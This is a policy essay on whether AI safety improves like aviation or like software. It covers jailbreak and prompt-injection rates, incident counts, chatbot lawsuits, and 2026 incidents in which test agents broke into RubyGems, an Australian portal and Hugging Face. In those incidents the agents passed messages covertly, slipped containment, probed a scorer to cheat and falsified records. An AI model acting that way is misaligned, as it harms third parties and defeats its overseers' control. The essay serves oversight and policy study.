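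xAI's Grok shows a weaker kind of learning. Experts had found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and found none in Grok 4.5. But the newer version did no better in the other four domains, and random search turned up more universal jailbreaks overall. A developer can repair the failures that attract most attention and still release a model that is no safer in general.

Lessons probably carry over best from one model to the next when the defence is separate from the model. Several companies now use separate programs to screen requests and answers, and the UK AI Security Institute links recent progress to such programs. A developer can keep a screening program when it replaces the model, much as CrowdStrike could keep its staged releases when it replaced its code. The program still has to improve, because a more capable model can be easier to attack if the defences around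 it stay the same.

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. The comparison holds only if the layers fail independently, but an attacker looks for one input that defeats them all, as the September 11 hijackers found one weakness shared by several defences.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads. In 2025 a flaw called EchoLeak showed that such text could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

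Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on the task. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

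If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The lower actual figure suggests that some test scenarios were easy to break while others resisted repeated attempts. Predicting long-run risk from a single-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the failures cluster.

Later models did much better on some tests:

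- On a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, one attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts.
- Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5.
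- OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections planted in outside material, by the company's October 2026 figures, which Cross reports. It resisted 99.99% of direct ones. An agent that met 100 planted attacks at that rate would follow about three.

Progress was uneven. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on safety tests for coding and computer use it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

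Some of the older tests have also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before wide release. In November the security company PromptArmor published a new set of attacks, which its *FrontierBreach* describes as the only known benchmark to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, but it is what one would expect when attackers change their methods and a test stays the same.

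The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Programmers can stop a similar attack on databases by keeping commands and data apart, but language models process both as text and don't reliably distinguish them. OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

### Defences outside the model

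Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. They compare building an AI model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In their view, training a model to refuse harmful requests hinders casual attackers but will always be brittle. Giving the model more personal information about users might help it judge what a request is for, but attackers could then steal that information.

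Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for requests with many innocent uses, such as writing a persuasive email. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the UK AI Security Institute found the most progress. The institute suggests that developers can more easily block categories of requests with few legitimate uses. Even for biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main checks on purchases of dangerous materials.

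Defences outside the model are also the natural response to an attack that nobody can fully prevent. A company can deny an email agent access to its payment system, or require a person to approve each transfer. A prompt injection might still fool the agent, but it could do much less damage. These limits keep working when the company changes models, though they make the agent less useful.

### Is a rising cost of attack a form of learning?

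After thirteen years, no defence reliably stops a determined attacker, which fits the software forecast. But an imperfect defence can still reduce harm. Hijackings fell sharply once capture became likely, and many people who would misuse AI will give up if an attack is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile. The best-defended models have become harder to attack, which therefore counts as real learning and fits the engineered-systems forecast.

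Whether a model's safeguards reduce total harm depends on what else attackers can use. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so what matters is the cost of getting past the safeguards of the easiest model capable of the task. In July 2026 that could be as little as $24, the estimate in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* for getting past only Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that models with freely available weights were four to eight months behind closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay a dangerous use by only months, though defenders can use that time to prepare.

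Attackers can also share what they find. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to discover, the discovery cost averages $14 per person. Automation can also offset stronger defences. If a new model takes 40 times as much effort to break but automation makes each unit of effort 100 times cheaper, breaking it costs 40% as much as breaking the old one did.

Success rates per attempt can hide the effect of persistence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance and Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing within one attempt when someone seeks help with chemical weapons. When Cisco tested 15 models, spreading attacks over several turns raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Some models, including all three versions of Amazon's Nova, did better in longer conversations, so a single-attempt ranking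 may not show which model is safest against a patient attacker.

Counting announced jailbreaks would be worse, because some are disputed. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher announced one for Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares these grades to the severity scores that security teams give software flaws. If developers applied such grades consistently, a fall in serious jailbreaks would be better evidence of progress than a fall in the total.

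The most informative measure would track, from year to year, the cost of getting help with a given serious harm from whichever available model is cheapest to break. Adaptive attackers would have to measure it with the best tools available at the time. If the engineered-systems forecast is right, that cost should keep rising across generations of models. If the software forecast is right, it should stay low, or drop back whenever a new model or a new kind of attack appears. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the closest existing measure, but it began only in July 2026 and does not yet include adaptive attacks.

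## Chatbots and generated media: incident counts and lawsuits

Jailbreak tests measure how easily someone could misuse a model. To find out how often AI hurts people, researchers mostly rely on databases of news reports. The best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

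### How an incident gets counted

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the harm or near miss, and they combine reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically in many languages. The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, almost eleven times the database's monthly rate in 2025.

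Both counts depend on journalists. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. According to a note on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), incidents have been getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Editors also add events long after they happen. The database gained 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that the last batch includes older events he went looking for. For example, he searched back through Kosovo's local news after seeing reports of AI-generated election videos there, and at least 15 of the new entries concern that country.

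Of the first 122 entries in the batch, 119 have dates, and only 41 of those dates fall between May and July 2026. Another 37 fall in 2025, enough to raise that year's total by about 10%. The jump from 109 entries to 148 is therefore very weak evidence that harm increased. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for such problems by estimating the usual delay before a report appears and using Google search trends to account for public attention.

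Such corrections cannot account for harms that never make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event to report. Mengesha and colleagues found only 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, although they estimate that 4 million such conversations took place in the United States that year.

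A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour around the start of 2026. The entire database had about a quarter that many entries by the end of July.

### Accidents and misuse

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to sort the database's entries by cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents they attribute to weak capability or robustness, as when a driverless car fails to detect a cyclist, has fallen each year since 2021, while the share caused intentionally has risen each year. About half of recorded incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. Booth reports that incidents in which malicious actors used AI have increased eightfold since 2022.

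Accidents appear to follow aviation's pattern and misuse software's, but the evidence for either is weak. The share of incidents caused by weak capability can fall even as their number rises. If weak capability caused 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 90 of 360 in a later one, its share would drop from 40% to 25%, though the number would have more than doubled. New deepfake tools could lower the share by adding thousands of frauds to the total, even if AI systems had become no more reliable.

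The eightfold rise also does not show that misuse became more common per use. Trout and colleagues estimate that use of AI grew about twentyfold between 2023 and 2025 alone. The classifications are uncertain too. The MIT AI Risk Repository says the language model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises readers to treat the trends as indicative. The data do support the narrower conclusion that deliberate misuse makes up a growing part of the AI harm journalists report.

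### Incidents per unit of use

Recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. The table shows each year's count divided by several measures of use. The figures come from Mengesha and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Trout and colleagues.

| Measure of use | 2025 level relative to 2024 | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw count) | n/a | 55% higher |
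| Monthly users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot | 1.6 times | 3% lower |
| US adults who got health information from chatbots | 2 times | 22% lower |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 2.6 times | 41% lower |
| US chatbot conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 3 times | 48% lower |
| Business spending on the most advanced AI | Over 4 times | Over 61% lower |

The ChatGPT row uses the average of each year's starting and ending user counts, which was about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025.

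The rate therefore either barely changed or fell by more than half, depending on the denominator. None of these denominators suits every incident. For false citations in court filings, the right one would be how often lawyers use AI. The victim of a deepfake scam may never have used AI, so the right denominator is the number of attempted scams, which nobody can count.

Counting by organization gives a less favourable result. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, though they may just have used more AI.

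The choice of numerator can reverse a trend. Database entries about chatbots and self-harm rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while conversations on the subject tripled, so entries per conversation doubled. Yet Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of these conversations that went badly fell by almost half. Journalists had probably become much more interested in the subject.

Their monthly assumptions suggest an even larger improvement late in the year. They assumed, based on OpenAI's ratings of its own models, that 60% of replies in such conversations were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By December, about 243 million Americans were using chatbots each week. If 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week, as in OpenAI's data, that would be about 19 million conversations a year. At an 8% failure rate, about 1.5 million would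 go badly, fewer than the estimated 2.4 million in 2024.

If these figures are right, OpenAI's corrections reduced total harm even as use grew very fast. Among chatbot harms, this is the best evidence for the engineered-systems forecast. But OpenAI graded its own models on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, and the calculation assumes that every other company's chatbot improved as much.

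### A forecast of incident counts

A January 2026 forecast projected that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Its model assumes that the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, with a change in that rate around 2021, and gives more weight to recent years. The projection implies growth of 43–62% a year over five years, so it largely extends the recent growth rate of 55%.

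The forecasters tested the model on 2022–2024. It did much better than a simple average of recent years for 2024, when incidents surged, but not for every year. The model treats incidents as independent, but editors add them in clusters like the one from Kosovo. It also assumes that growth won't level off and that new laws won't reduce incidents. One person had compiled half of the reports, so the future count may depend heavily on how much time a few editors have.

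The forecast can help editors and regulators plan for the number of reports they will have to handle. It can't help much in choosing between the two base rates, because it doesn't measure how much AI is used.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards. Unlike the businesses that lost money in the CrowdStrike outage, the families don't face the economic loss rule, because someone died. They still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person was already unwell.

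If a chatbot is legally a product, someone suing the company behind it can argue that its design was defective, without having to show that the company was careless. The company may reply that a chatbot provides a service, or that its output is speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court had reviewed it when Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

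On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They accuse it of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and of misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

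OpenAI replied that it already had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It also wants industry-wide rules. It said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productive work. These figures describe teenage users overall, so they don't rebut the allegations, which concern a small number of vulnerable users. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits.

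The states are suing under consumer protection laws. They can usually win such cases by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

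Such suits can be very expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Boeing expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to cost about the same amount. But 42 attorneys general had begun suing Meta in 2023, and children kept using its products while the suits were pending.

### Who will insure AI, and who should be liable?

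Insurance can spread the cost of lawsuits and reward caution, but only if insurers know which customers are careful. Trout and colleagues say that most AI risk is now covered by cyber and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A careless company may therefore pay no more than a careful one. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported mature oversight of AI agents.

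Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, so victims may go unpaid if a company can't afford the damages. Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell policies that explicitly cover AI instead, with prices based partly on tests of the customer's system. The lead author has a commercial interest in this market because he works for a company that insures AI. The paper still recommends excluding some losses, especially those from a failure at one of the three model developers behind over 80% of business use, because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

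Several proposals would settle who is liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to software. Another option is to make one party solely liable to victims, as the Paris and Vienna Conventions do with the operator of a nuclear plant, so that victims don't have to work out which company in a long supply chain was at fault. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, a co-author of the insurance study, wants larger punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risks they took even if no catastrophe happened. Other scholars would limit punitive damages, because insurers find unpredictable awards hard to cover.

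Liability can also discourage companies from recording their own failures. McGregor (2026), who heads the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database, points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that engineers need accident data to improve a product, but the same data can expose its maker to product liability. Aviation reduces this problem with confidential reporting and investigations that are separate from lawsuits. AI has few comparable protections. McGregor suggests that governments could collect accident data themselves, since they use AI extensively.

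### What would count as aviation-like pressure

The strongest pressure on an aircraft manufacturer is the threat that a regulator will ground its planes. Something similar happened to Grok in January 2026, when Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it over the sexualized images. Amid the outcry, xAI quickly restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. But a grounding usually lasts until the regulator has checked the repair, and xAI's own announcement doesn't establish that the fix worked.

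Chatbot developers would face pressure much closer to aviation's if an order suspended a feature until independent testers confirmed it was fixed, if a settlement required such testing and made the results public, or if insurance became much cheaper for developers whose systems passed. A large payment alone would put less pressure on them, especially if it came years later and was less than the feature had earned.

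Nobody knows how much AI incidents have cost companies so far. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose in filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing omits the relevant risk, the comparison doesn't show whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company didn't disclose the cost.

The fall in unsatisfactory replies about self-harm is also poor evidence that lawsuits make chatbots safer. The first big improvement came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued the company on 26 August, too late to have caused that improvement. Their suit may have hastened the October update, though, and OpenAI had already seen the risk from earlier suits against Character.AI.

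## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and what was learned from them

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during training or testing. No user had asked for these attacks and the developers had not intended them, so they were misalignment rather than misuse. The break-ins are the best chance so far to see whether AI developers learn from failures the way aircraft manufacturers and regulators do.

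### What happened

On 11 and 12 May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby, with unwanted packages. Three outside researchers later counted more than 2,000 submissions and attributed them to OpenAI's agents. *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam) reports that the agents were using the site to collect public information from three London councils, and that RubyGems stopped accepting new users until 16 May. Some packages also tried to steal other users' access keys, but RubyGems found no evidence that any attempt succeeded. OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

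On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and gained access to public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The largest known attack came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full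 control of one and obtained limited private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

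The known harm was small, and none of these accounts describes an injury. In aviation's terms, the break-ins were closer to near misses than crashes.

The break-ins are also hard to turn into a harm rate. OpenAI's July test launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 4% of them. But the agents did not fail independently, so a forecaster could reasonably count 700 failures or one. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and one later assigned work to many others.

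### Detecting a break-in

Break-ins by AI agents can go unnoticed at first, whereas an airliner crash is obvious without special monitoring. OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and the earlier break-ins took much longer to identify.

| Target | Start of the break-in | How the link to OpenAI came to light | Time until the target learned of it |
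|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Outside researchers' report | About 4 months |
| Australian government | 18 June | OpenAI's review of old activity | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI's security alert and investigation | About 10 days |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, after the agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's network.

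OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the run continued. OpenAI took the affected service offline only after it failed on 4 July, and the people who handled that failure did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Lion Air's fatal flight followed a similar lapse in communication between crews.

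OpenAI often uses automated monitors to read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the breach was avoidable, which is also Downer's view of the 737 MAX crashes.

A target that notices an attack may still be unable to tell who is behind it. RubyGems says its own evidence cannot show that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The researchers relied on clues such as "oai" in package names and similarities to another incident, in which agents had used public wikis to exchange messages. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters wrote about it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and the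 programmer Simon Willison asks in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) how many similar incidents remain undiscovered.

### The investigation and its findings

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, less than six weeks after its security alert and far sooner than the 12 months that air accident investigators aim for. METR and Redwood published their findings the same day.

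Their investigation was much narrower than an official air accident inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned corrections. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

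Even this limited investigation changed the explanation of the break-in. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

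The correct diagnosis matters because hiding the answers would not have removed this motive. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during that run.

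Investigators of AI incidents, unlike air accident investigators, may have to rely on records that the system under investigation has altered. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

### Did the corrections work?

OpenAI's first correction failed within days. After the outage on 4 July, it rebuilt the affected service, removed the agents' access and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Blocking accounts at RubyGems may not have ended the problem either. Rietta (2026), in *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI*, says the researchers found agents still using the site in June.

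The agents behaved more like adaptive adversaries than faulty parts, because they looked for another opening when one was closed. Closing openings one at a time is therefore likely to give AI a safety record like software's.

But developers can change an agent's tendencies, unlike a criminal's. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some agents in the original incident had refused to join the attack. These findings fit the engineered-systems forecast better, although the hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a test based on one known failure.

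OpenAI has since made broader changes:

- It requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
- It is building more isolated test environments and training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

Like separate screening programs, the monitors and isolated environments can outlast any one model, while lessons from retraining may not.

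OpenAI also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. This resembled the grounding of the 737 MAX, except that the company itself decided when to stop and would decide when to resume.

### Recurrence at other companies

OpenAI reported the weaknesses its agents had found to the software's maker and helped with Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI's published report also gave other developers a chance to check for the same problems. They had good reason to check, because *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests. They did so in 8–14% of cases, which the institute considers a lower bound.

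Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own, but they did not necessarily ignore a known lesson, because a company may search its records and then announce an old break-in. OpenAI found the Australian breach that way in mid-August. The failure to learn was clearer within OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs in late May, before both the Australian and Hugging Face breaches.

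### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, sets a much higher threshold for reporting than US rules on car defects. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is difficult to judge.

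California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet this threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer only has to give basic facts and a short description. SB 53 does not authorize the state's emergency services office to require a technical investigation or to share the report with other developers who may have the same problem.

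The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that lawmakers defined the term for AI systems with a specific purpose, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. None of these clearly includes stealing data from a website, since "property" seems to mean physical objects.

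The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code that OpenAI signed contains a similar rule, but neither document binds the courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and EU regulators had a stronger claim to a report because OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July.

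OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU about the Australian breach. The Australian government waited almost three months to be told. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox on 10 September. OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but it later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency first asked OpenAI for details 12 days after the email arrived.

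### Proposals for better reporting

California has begun to reconsider its threshold. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events even if they cause no harm, including an autonomous cyberattack by a model and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. Such events are easier to recognize than a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

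GovAI and LawAI both want developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both also want independent investigations, which would require developers to preserve evidence. LawAI would require developers to keep it for five years, and would let the state compel testimony and send confidential alerts to other developers. GovAI also wants someone to check whether developers have made the corrections they promised, and wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. With easier tracing, RubyGems might have known whom to contact in May.

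A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, like the protection the FAA gives pilots.

This protection could conflict with efforts to hold developers responsible. LawAI wants prosecutors to test whether existing US hacking law covers the break-ins, and Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly let agents gain unauthorized access. A company facing prosecution has less reason to volunteer evidence. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting prompt reports of honest mistakes but still punishing recklessness and concealment.

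### Inspectors and approval before release

Two developers have given outsiders access without waiting for new laws. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR has shown some independence by publishing a critical review of Anthropic's risk report the same month.

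OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Evaluators inside a company could see test results like those Boeing kept from the FAA, but unlike bank examiners or the FAA, they have no government authority.

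Congress could provide that authority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to type certification because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

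Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents attacked during a test and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The SAFE AI Act's inspectors would be better placed to prevent this kind of incident, though most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Is this what early aviation looked like?

The break-ins give some support to Higgins's comparison of today's AI industry with early flight. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI investigated quickly, invited outsiders in, published the causes and changed its procedures at considerable cost. The breach had hurt nobody, whereas aviation learned many of its lessons from fatal crashes.

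Most of these steps were voluntary, which weakens this argument. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face and Australian breaches, but outsiders exposed its role in the wiki and RubyGems incidents. LawAI warns that competition could lead a developer to change its mind about how much to disclose. During its investigation, METR worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. It says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

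Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. After investigating its agents, OpenAI delayed valuable research and drew public criticism, including from Australia's prime minister. A competitor that searched its records less carefully could avoid the delay and the criticism, and under California's current law it would rarely have to report what it did find.

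## Nuclear reactors and failures without precedent

The break-ins of 2026 did little harm, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. If one ever does, it will be a type of failure that no accident record includes. Nuclear engineers once had to forecast such a failure when they estimated how likely a reactor was to melt down before they had much experience of running one. Their estimates can now be compared with decades of reactor operation.

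### Predicted and actual meltdowns

A meltdown happens when a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radiation. Engineers estimate its probability by listing the sequences of faults that could cause it, assigning a probability to each fault and combining the results. A 1957 US study examined how much damage a major accident could do. Downer says that WASH-1400, a 1975 study, ended such studies by concluding that major accidents were too improbable to be worth considering.

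Reactors have melted down far more often than official assessments predicted. Downer cites one estimate of a serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and another of one per 1,300 to 3,600. The rate depends partly on whether the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan counts as one meltdown or three. With about 400 reactors running, one per 3,000 reactor-years means a meltdown every seven or eight years.

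*Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, reports a larger discrepancy. It counts 23 core melts, 32 times as many as theory predicts. Human error caused 17 of them, but technical faults alone caused one per 2,461 reactor-years, more than eight times the theoretical rate. These figures imply a theoretical rate of about one melt per 20,000 reactor-years and an actual rate of about one per 640. The count must use a broader definition of a meltdown than Downer's sources do. Based on those sources' figures, the theoretical rate was too low by a factor of about 6 to 15.

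### Too few reactors, and too varied

Downer argues that experience can never confirm reliability predictions for reactors the way it has for airliners. Suppose that 400 reactors had all run for 60 years without an accident. By the rule of three, those 24,000 reactor-years would show only that the meltdown rate was below about 1 in 8,000 per reactor-year. Downer says even a perfect record since the start of the nuclear age would fall a factor of ten short of demonstrating the reliability that regulators require.

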